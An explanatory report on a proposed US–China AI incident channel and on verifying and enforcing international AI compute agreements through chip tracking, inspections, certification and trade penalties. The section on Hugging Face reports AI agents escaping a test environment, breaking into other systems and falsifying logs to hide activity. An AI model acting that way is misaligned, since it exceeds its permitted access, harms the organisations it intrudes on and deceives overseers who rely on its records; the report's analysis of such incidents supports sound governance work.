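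InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify what information the two sides would share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody has explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces during the same visit. It is unclear how the channel and the memorandum would fit together, since an AI agent inside a military network could fall under either.

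Chinese commentators saw the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, wrote that the next talks should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what to do if a country fails to report. The commentary, which appears in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, also called for a shared definition of serious loss of control. Of the proposed reporting rules, the one on failure to report is the most ambitious, because a penalty would make reporting mandatory rather than voluntary.

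Officials had scheduled the next session of the US–China AI dialogue for 27 November, after a first session in September under Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear from public statements whether the officials met on 27 November, and by early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working.

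### The Cold War hotline

Supporters often compare the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters because written messages gave translators and leaders time to think. The agreement specified the cable route, equipment and encryption, and operators tested the line every hour.

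The hotline agreement did not define a crisis either, but its users were heads of government, who could recognise a nuclear crisis without a definition. Officials running an AI channel would more often have to decide whether a strange event of uncertain importance was worth a call. A closer model is the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents between the United States and the Soviet Union. It obliges each side to notify the other immediately of, for example, an unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

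Governments own nuclear weapons and normally learn quickly when something goes wrong with one, but an AI incident will probably begin inside a company. Triolo therefore thinks both governments need domestic rules requiring large developers to report serious incidents before they set a threshold for telling each other. The United States has no such federal law, so its government might learn of an incident from the victim or the press.

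The hotline's record still gives some reason for optimism. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft taking off nearby were only going to investigate. An AI channel could serve the same purpose. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* piece in which Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would now assure the other that AI agents in its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack.

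Such an assurance works only if the other side answers and believes it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An attacker could also use the channel to pass off a real cyberattack as an accident. That is one reason to want regular contact beforehand, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking".

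### What an alert about Hugging Face would have needed

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

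A useful alert system would have had to send several different messages. The deadlines below are rough judgements about how soon each recipient would need its message, and no existing rule sets them.

| Recipient | How soon | What the alert should contain | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Within an hour of discovery | The accounts and internet addresses the agents used, what they may have reached, and whom to call | Block the agents, preserve records and replace passwords |
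| US government | The same day | Which model was involved, whether all copies have stopped, and other possible targets | Warn those targets and check its own networks |
| Governments of other affected countries | The same day | Evidence that it was an accident, and whether it is over | Look for damage and avoid treating it as an attack |
| Other developers and AI institutes | Within weeks | How the containment failed and how the agents hid | Look for the same weakness in their own tests |

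The first message is urgent because agents work fast. If 700 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take about 250,000 actions an hour. The message also has to go out before the developer knows everything that happened. Agents that falsify logs may mislead their own developer, so the message should state which facts come from records that the agents could not have changed. Hugging Face could then use its own records to confirm or correct OpenAI's.

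The last message matters because similar incidents have happened elsewhere. LB.ua reports that Google, Anthropic and Meta have also described agents that hacked other companies during safety tests. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports Amodei's warning that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is even partly right, the Hugging Face incident was a mild warning, valuable mainly for what other developers learned from it.

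Existing and proposed rules are bad at catching warning signs that involve little or no harm. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could argue that a safety exercise is exempt. The European category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits such cases better. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define an AI incident by its consequences, such as injury or property loss, so an escape that the developer stopped in time would be a near miss rather than an incident.

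The channel between the United States and China might also have gone unused. Hugging Face is an American company, so an American model's break-in there would meet Triolo's test only if it reached something in China, and Chan's only if it caused serious harm. But Chinese developers run agents too, so Beijing would have had good reason to want to know how the containment failed. A channel only for emergencies would therefore miss much of the useful information, and the two governments would also need a slower exchange of lessons.

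### Reasons to keep quiet

Chatham House points out that developers have commercial reasons to hide what their systems can do and security reasons not to disclose weaknesses. An incident report may reveal that a company has a more capable model than its competitors thought. The first three messages in the table need little of this detail, so protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to delay them. Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to the fourth message, which is useful only if it explains what went wrong.

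Explaining how a break-in worked could also help attackers. Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw privately and give it time, often 90 days, to fix the flaw before they publish. This works less well between rival states. Since 2021 China has required companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours, and American researchers have found that China's intelligence ministry gets access to the reports. American agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use. An alert between the two governments should therefore identify the affected systems and say whether the danger is over, without explaining how to repeat the break-in.

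State secrecy is harder to overcome. An AI agent that escaped from a military programme could easily look like an attack, so a rival would badly need to know about the escape. But to warn the rival, the government responsible would have to admit that the programme exists and that it had lost control of the agent. Trump has already set a limit on openness with China. "I'm not looking to open it up", he told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News.

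Companies may also under-report because reporting can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, while staying silent often has no consequences. American aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The regulator also normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. An AI scheme could offer developers similar protection for reporting near misses, but anonymity would be difficult with so few frontier developers and impossible in a channel with only two members.

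### Whether sharing builds trust

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that talks could serve as a confidence-building measure. Many supporters of stricter agreements also hope that states that have learned to exchange warnings will later trust each other's promises of restraint.

The example of states A and B shows when this would work. With those numbers, A should hold back if it is at least 59% confident that B will too. Suppose A starts at 40% and learns from its own intelligence that B has had a serious accident. If B is the kind of state that would hold back, it reports accidents 90% of the time, and if it would race, 50% of the time. When B reports the accident, A's confidence rises to 55% (0.36 divided by 0.66). A second report raises it to 68%, enough for A to hold back. But if B hides the first accident, A's confidence falls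 to 12%, and two later reports would raise it only to 30%, still below where it started.

The result depends entirely on the gap between 90% and 50%. A racing state loses little by reporting a minor accident, so it may report as often as a cautious one, in which case its reports are no evidence of its intentions. A report is better evidence when it damages the state that makes it, for instance by exposing a failure in a military programme. A also needs its own way to discover accidents, since otherwise it cannot tell whether a state that reports none had none or hid them. Information sharing therefore cannot replace inspections.

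Sharing information about incidents could make the race worse. Trump said in September that the United States led China by at least a year. A Chinese alert about agents as capable as those that entered Hugging Face would suggest a smaller lead, and some American officials would take that as a reason to speed up.

The practical benefits are more certain than any growth in trust. To run a channel, both governments would need agreed definitions, trained staff and domestic reporting rules, and a stricter agreement could use all three. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in the same month that they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, but it probably did little to cause the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis had given the two governments reason to want both. Chatham House expects that durable rules for AI may also emerge only in response to a crisis. Governments with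 a channel already working would be better able to manage that crisis, and could negotiate afterwards from an agreed record of it.

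## Checking that states comply

A state cannot rely on others to report their own violations, so a strict agreement needs verification that works even if they lie. Most proposals focus on AI chips, because the algorithms and data that developers also need are files that are easy to copy and hide. Frontier training takes thousands of these expensive, specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that, besides TSMC and ASML, the supply chain depends on just three makers of high-bandwidth memory.

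Chips are still harder to police than uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they aren't radioactive, so border detectors can't find them. A stolen AI server also looks much like any other computer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Such searches would be difficult because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them probably without AI chips, and developers may learn to train one model across many sites.

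### Counting new chips

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number there and follow the chip through packaging and assembly to a registered data centre. Each company that handled it would sign for it, so a missing chip would leave a gap in the records. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry of chip owners and locations in under a year.

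The United States already controls part of this chain. Since 19 November 2026, chip factories and packaging companies anywhere in the world have needed an American licence to transfer certain advanced chips, unless the chips' designer has approved or authorised status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But a treaty would also need inspectors in China's factories. The inspectors could count finished chips without seeing the designs, though they would work close to some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

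Koopmanschap and Barten expect this layer to hold up well, because nobody can currently build a frontier chip factory in secret. If tracking failed, governments could halt chip production.

### Finding chips already sold

Chips sold before an agreement are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has located the data centres that house 15% of the chips.

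Timing a chip's replies to a server at a known location can help to prove where the chip is. The server sends a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai. The check reveals only the chip's rough location, so it gives away little secret information. It is also cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

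Nvidia is developing a version of this. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and think it could be in use within about a year, while Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years. The estimates differ partly because Avellar and Grunewald mainly want to stop smugglers, while Scher and Thiergart assume a state that might spend billions on cheating. Such a state could extract a chip's key and use it in another device, which would respond from where the chip is supposed to be. Verification for a treaty between great powers has to work against that kind of state. The method also can't locate a chip that is in storage or offline.

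Inspectors could instead ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Staff at one American supercomputing centre already replace about nine in every 2,000 AI chips each year because of faults, so removing a few more would cause little disruption.

Congress may soon require checks on exported chips. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that in early December 2026, the last lawmaker who had to approve the Chip Security Act agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. The March version of the act would give the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) explains that location checks are only one option. The bill covers chips abroad, but under a treaty China would also want to check chips inside the United States.

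### Detecting undeclared data centres

If a state hid chips before signing, other members have to find the building that houses them, which is harder when the building is smaller. The training times below assume, as before, that each H100 runs at half its full speed.

| H100s at the site | What is noticeable from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment on a small building; 10 megawatts of power | 2 days | 8 months |
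| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets; 1 megawatt | 3 weeks | 6 years |
| 100 | Little or nothing; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months | 63 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Satellites could therefore be very useful for enforcing a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, because a site too small for them to recognise would need years to reach that cap. They are much less useful for enforcing the draft halt's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could exceed in three weeks.

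A state trying to hide a site can also generate its own electricity or build underground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Electricity records would help only if the local utility cooperated. Sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, but someone must already know where to put them.

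Intelligence agencies may do better than these public estimates suggest. Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, so this kind of monitoring requires little from the inspected state. The detecting state's secrets are at greater risk, since an agency with a spy inside a secret project may be unable to prove what it knows without exposing the spy.

### Inspecting declared data centres

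Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as established and highly effective, but invasive. Inspectors compare the chips' serial numbers with the registry. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits can show whether anyone has moved a chip.

A criminal case shows how owners might cheat. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with copied serial numbers to fool inspectors, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against replicas by switching on a sample of the chips and having them authenticate with their secret keys. They also need to arrive at short notice. The Chip Security Act lists on-site audits as an optional mechanism but describes them only as "periodic". Rehman criticises this wording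 because it doesn't require random or short-notice visits, and owners who know the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Inspection by video is cheaper, but AI can now fake a live feed, so inspectors would have to make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code.

Inspectors don't have to check every chip. Suppose owners misuse 1% of the registered chips and inspectors check 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are in order is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip. That chance is almost the same for 100,000 registered chips as for 20 million.

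The calculation assumes above all that every chip is registered. If the misused chips are missing from the registry, inspectors could check every registered chip and still find nothing. It also assumes that owners can't predict or influence which chips are selected, and that a check always reveals misuse. If a check reveals misuse only half the time, the chance of finding a misused chip falls to 78%.

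One percent is also a lot of chips, 200,000 if the world has 20 million. If a cheat misused only 10,000, or one chip in 2,000, 300 checks would have a 14% chance of finding one. Inspectors would need about 6,000 checks to get back to 95%. Travelling to randomly chosen chips around the world is expensive, so inspectors would probably choose buildings and check many chips in each. But if all the misused chips are in one of 100 data centres, visiting five at random gives only a 5% chance of finding them.

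### Telling training from the use of finished models

Confirming that a chip is at its registered location does not show whether it is being used for a banned purpose. Companies use the same chips to train models and to run finished ones (inference). If the rules ban large training runs but allow existing models to stay in use, checking compliance requires a way to distinguish training from inference.

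Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast chips can communicate. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights, while chips that run a finished chatbot mostly receive and send text. A data centre could therefore connect its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each training step produces 200 gigabytes of corrections. A link that carries one megabyte a second can handle a lot of text, but it would take more than two days to send the corrections for a single step, and training takes thousands of steps.

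Inspectors could check these limits by looking at cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. But such slow links would rule out most work with images and video, and researchers may find ways to train with much less communication. The method also works better for a high cap on training compute than for a low one, because a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months without any outside link.

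Another approach is to account for the chips' time. The operator logs every job and gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, which hides the content but would expose any later change. Inspectors choose some jobs and repeat parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the log was accurate for those jobs. The inspectors then have to show that the unexplained time is too little for a violation. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, an unexplained 5% is equivalent to 500 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under seven weeks. To rule that out over a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the time.

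Hardware could automate much of this. Features inside the chips could record what they do, but a rival government would find them hard to trust, because nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) see more promise in separate devices attached to the network. These can use older and simpler technology, which both sides could inspect or even manufacture together. They think such devices might be ready after several months of focused work, while new chips would take years to replace the old ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, however, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect cheaters to be able to get around both kinds of hardware until researchers make substantial progress.

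Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Secrecy is a large part of the difficulty, because a model's code and weights may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, especially if its armed forces use the model. The proposed solution is for a trusted data centre to report only whether a job complied. Each government would then need to be confident that the other had not tampered with the data centre. The fallback is to switch chips off, which is easy to verify but gives up all the useful computing the chips could have provided.

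### Learning of forbidden research

Monitoring chips is much less useful for enforcing limits on research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Larger experiments, which researchers often also need, are easier to notice.

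Scher, who also led the work on the draft halt, lists 28 ways to verify research limits or make them more credible. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most promising against secret projects, and neither needs new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a similar reward for people who report illegal chip exports. A treaty could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

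The more people know about a project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their relatives.

Inspectors could also interview researchers and compare their accounts. Interviews could start quickly too, but Baker and colleagues point out that their value depends on how well people lie. Lie detectors are too unreliable to solve this problem. At known AI companies, software could scan code for forbidden methods and alert a human only when it found something suspicious. This would expose fewer trade secrets than having an inspector read everything, but someone would still have to make sure that the company had submitted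 all its code.

These methods could easily turn into political surveillance, as Scher acknowledges. They will also become less effective if AI systems take over the research, since a secret project would then need fewer people who might reveal it. Inspectors could monitor what people ask AI models to do on registered chips, but not on hidden ones.

### What each tool needs to have verified

| Tool | What inspectors need to establish | Whom they have to watch | Main difficulty |
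|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | What someone did with a model | Anyone who can run one | The act may need few chips and leave little trace |
| Cap on training | How much compute went into a run | Anyone with enough chips to break the cap | Some chips may be missing from the registry |
| Certification | That the model in use is the one that passed, and that the tests were honest | Developers who need a certificate | Passing the tests may not mean the model is safe |

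A training cap is easier to verify than most use bans because it limits a quantity that depends on physical equipment. Compliance with many use bans depends on what a person intended or what software did at a particular moment. A government could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval before it fires, then change the software the next day. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules on AI weapons as verifiable only to a very limited extent today and to a limited extent even after five years of work. Bans on selling a product are much easier to check because sellers have to advertise it.

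Certification has the advantage that developers want to pass. A developer can give assessors a digital fingerprint of its model, which lets them confirm later that customers are using the same version. Some existing chips can also run an agreed test without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the assessor, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand a determined state. These methods don't make the test better at detecting danger. A developer working in secret won't apply for a certificate, so a country that wanted to be sure no uncertified models existed would still have to count chips.

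### Smaller, scattered and secret projects

Verification gets harder every year because more efficient algorithms require a lower cap, so inspectors have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones should work for longer, because inspectors already know about those chips.

Spreading training over many places also makes it harder to detect by satellite. A hundred containers with 100 H100s each hold as many chips as a 10,000-chip data centre, but none of them would stand out in a satellite image. Slow connections between the containers would make training less efficient. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this loss would be small, so that their proposals would still work if developers solved the problem. A chip registry works better than satellites here because it includes chips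 wherever they are.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for research limits. A state could develop new methods at a small hidden site and then use them on its large declared clusters. To catch this, inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the code that runs on declared clusters. The state would then have to keep its project small or risk exposure, but these inspections would not stop a project that needed only the hidden chips.

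### When partial verification is enough

No layer of verification is reliable alone, but a state that cheats has to get past all of them. If three layers work independently and each has a 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 78%. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers for this reason. Real layers are less independent, because a government that controls a site can deceive the inspectors, tamper with the cameras and intimidate the staff.

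Partial verification can still change what states do. In the earlier example, A needs to be about 59% confident that B will hold back. Suppose A starts at 40%, and inspectors catch a cheat 70% of the time and never accuse an honest state. If they find nothing, A's confidence rises to 69%, which is enough. Catching slightly more than half of all cheats would also be enough.

This reply is weaker for superintelligence, because a single undetected violation could be fatal. The chance of catching a violation in time depends partly on breakout time, which is how long a state would need to reach the forbidden capability after deciding to break an agreement. Suppose inspectors and whistleblowers have a combined 10% chance of exposing a secret project each month. They would have a 98% chance of exposing a three-year project before it succeeds, but only a 19% chance if the project takes two months.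 A cap well below the dangerous level lengthens breakout time, while better algorithms shorten it.

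## Rewarding membership and punishing breaches

Detection alone does not stop violations. In the simplest model of deterrence, a government keeps an agreement if the penalty for cheating, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is greater than the gain. If inspectors would catch a quarter of violations, the penalty must be more than four times the gain.

Those who cheat can also choose their method, so Baker and colleagues expect the overall chance of detection to be roughly that of the weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of illegal training in declared data centres but only 10% at hidden sites. A government that can use either will choose a hidden site, and the penalty must then be ten times the gain to deter it.

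Penalties imposed after a state has built a superintelligence may never be large enough to deter it. A state that controlled its superintelligence could probably ignore sanctions, and if it lost control, there might be nobody left to impose them. Other countries therefore have to stop the project before it succeeds, which means detecting the breach and responding in less time than the state needs to finish.

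### The time available to respond

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a country has 100,000 H100s in a declared data centre. At 40% of full speed, the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days. If inspectors come once a quarter, the country can start a run the day after a visit and finish two months before the next one. Even if it didn't know the inspection dates, a visit would fall during the run at most about a third of the time.

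A visit on day 28 would leave little time to respond. If other members need ten days to agree on a response and carry it out, inspectors have to come at least every 19 days, or leave cameras and sensors running between visits.

The draft halt's lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would give members more time, because the same cluster would break it after seven hours, having done only 1% of the work needed to reach 10²⁶. But if algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, the 29 days would shrink to about ten. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping AI chips may make breakout too quick. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

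The time available to expose cheating can also shrink while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap narrows. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so catching up would take only 8.6 months if the follower started cheating after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. A system that exposes cheating after ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

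Gan then asks how long monitoring would be worth its cost. In the example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an unpunished breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter it, because a country that gets caught ends up in the race. As the window shrinks, keeping the chance at 32% takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months this costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it would not work even at the start if monitoring cost twice as much.

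The dates depend on assumed payoffs, so they shouldn't be taken literally. The model also counts a follower as successful once it overtakes the paused leader, although in Gan's simulation the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first. The more general lesson is that the longer a pause lasts, the faster its inspections need to be, unless it also limits the supply of chips. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production.

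In Gan's model, the honest country punishes a breakout by resuming its own development. The threat is believable because the honest country, like state A in the earlier example, prefers to race once its rival is racing. But carrying out the threat restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, so most proposals use other penalties.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

One option is to restrict trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries' regulation of AI, an approach called jurisdictional certification. National regulators would continue to inspect companies, partly because countries with leading developers would not want international inspectors to learn their secrets. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

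To earn a certificate, a country might have to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips and other things needed to develop AI.

In an invented country, C, a company runs a data centre with 20,000 chips and sells AI services worth $2 billion a year, 70% of them to certified countries. C has a licensing law, but its regulator has only five employees, who have never visited the data centre. The organisation's auditors check both that the law exists and that officials enforce it, so they refuse C a certificate.

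Each certified country then applies its own import law, and the company loses $1.4 billion in yearly sales. Chip deliveries stop, and manufacturers in C may also lose customers if they use the company's AI to design their products. C's government could hire 100 more regulators for perhaps $20 million a year, far less than the country is losing. While it trains them, it could ask the organisation to monitor the company on its behalf, with C's courts imposing any fines. The auditors return, find that the law now works and certify C, and trade resumes.

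In a stronger version of the proposal, C would also have to restrict its own trade with uncertified countries to keep its certificate. Penalties between countries are often weak because each government would rather leave the burden of imposing them to others. Under this rule, a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. But the system depends on a few large markets. If a country that bought half of the company's exports left, C would have much less reason to stay, and Trager and colleagues accept that such a departure could lead others to follow.

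The import ban would be hard to apply. Customs officers can't tell by looking at a chair whether its designer used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues describe how the timber industry records each step from forest to shop, but a manufacturer may use dozens of AI tools without keeping a similar record. A ban on the AI services themselves would be much easier to enforce than a ban on everything made with them.

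It would also be easier to defend under trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let governments restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily. A WTO panel may ask how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues think their restrictions could pass, especially if they follow an international standard. That is plausible for restrictions on a dangerous model, but less so for restrictions on ordinary goods such as chairs. In practice, governments may worry more about retaliation than about losing a case. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019, so a losing government could leave the case unresolved by appealing.

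The threat works on C because C wants to sell AI. A government that is secretly building superintelligence for its armed forces has nothing to sell yet, and the proposal covers only civilian AI. Certification could stop developers from moving to countries with lax rules, but it would do little about a state programme except make chips harder to get.

### What aviation, shipping and banking show

Trager and colleagues base their design on three existing systems. In each, an international body assesses countries but leaves most of the punishment to others.

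| Industry | Who assesses countries | Who imposes the penalty | What a failing country risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Other governments | Its airlines' access to foreign airports |
| Shipping | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Port authorities | Delays, detention or refusal of entry for its ships |
| Banking | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Banks and investors, and governments in the worst cases | Foreign payments and investment |

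The aviation system has a good record. Trager and colleagues note that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. But better aircraft and navigation must explain much of this. Mexico's case is better evidence of the system's effect. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration, which checks foreign regulators against ICAO's standards, found that Mexico's fell short and lowered the country's status. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its status in 2023.

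Shipping shows how companies can get around such a system. Shipowners may register a vessel in a country they have no other connection with, and many choose one with low taxes and light regulation. Port inspections limit this, because a ship registered in a lightly regulated country still has to dock somewhere. But a "shadow fleet" of old, poorly insured tankers carries sanctioned oil between ports that will accept these ships. AI developers could similarly move to an uncertified country and sell to other uncertified countries.

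The best measurements come from banking. The FATF, which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, puts countries with weak controls on a public grey list and the worst on a black list. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that grey-listing caused a large fall in the money entering a country. The fall averaged 7.6% of GDP, according to *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a summary of the research by the law firm White & Case. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, used the exact dates of the announcements to separate their effect from that of a country's existing problems. It found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. In a country with a yearly GDP of $400 billion, that would be $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a quarter.

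These studies measure how much a listing hurts, but there is also some evidence that countries respond to it. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The United Arab Emirates, for example, joined the grey list in March 2022, tightened its enforcement and left the list two years later. But the compliance figures mostly reflect whether countries have passed the required laws, and the FATF found in 2022 that countries were much worse at applying them. Nobody knows how much this has reduced money laundering. An AI organisation would have the same difficulty, and a limit on training would do very little if countries didn't enforce it.

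Powerful countries tend to escape the harshest treatment. The FATF's 2016 evaluation found that the United States didn't comply with a core rule on identifying the real owners of companies, but it was never grey-listed. One such failing is not enough for a listing. In February 2023 the FATF suspended Russia's membership over the invasion of Ukraine without putting it on the grey list or the black list. China and the United States, which have the leading AI developers, also have large home markets, so losing foreign customers would hurt them much less than it would hurt C.

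*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, points out that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations may underestimate how much diplomacy has changed, since governments now often prefer to adapt existing bodies or make non-binding deals. This is a bigger problem for a new UN agency than for a copy of the FATF, which has no founding treaty.

### Chips and other benefits

Access to chips can be used to reward countries as well as to penalise them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, members may export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only if international safeguards apply to it. Belfield's agreement would let a country import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency confirmed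 that the country regulated frontier AI properly.

Belfield notes that many steps in chip production depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The governments of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be enough to start. A country could not rely on a stockpile for long, because newer chips soon make older ones uncompetitive. Belfield accepts that a ban would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, but replies that existing export controls already encourage both.

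Those controls cut China off from the best chips when Belfield was writing. The agreement would instead have let China buy them if it accepted safeguards. The difference matters because a country that expects the same treatment whatever it does has no reason to change.

However, withholding chips takes years to have its full effect. In the breakout example, the country already has the 100,000 chips it needs, so a ban on new ones would not delay it. It could also rent chips abroad. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the draft halt would restrict non-members' access to cloud computing.

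A faster method would be to build the penalty into the chip. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party regularly renews a digital permission. If each permission lasted ten days, other members could interrupt the 29-day run by refusing to renew it. But few governments would want a rival to be able to switch off their data centres. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its chips sold in China could be tracked or shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied.

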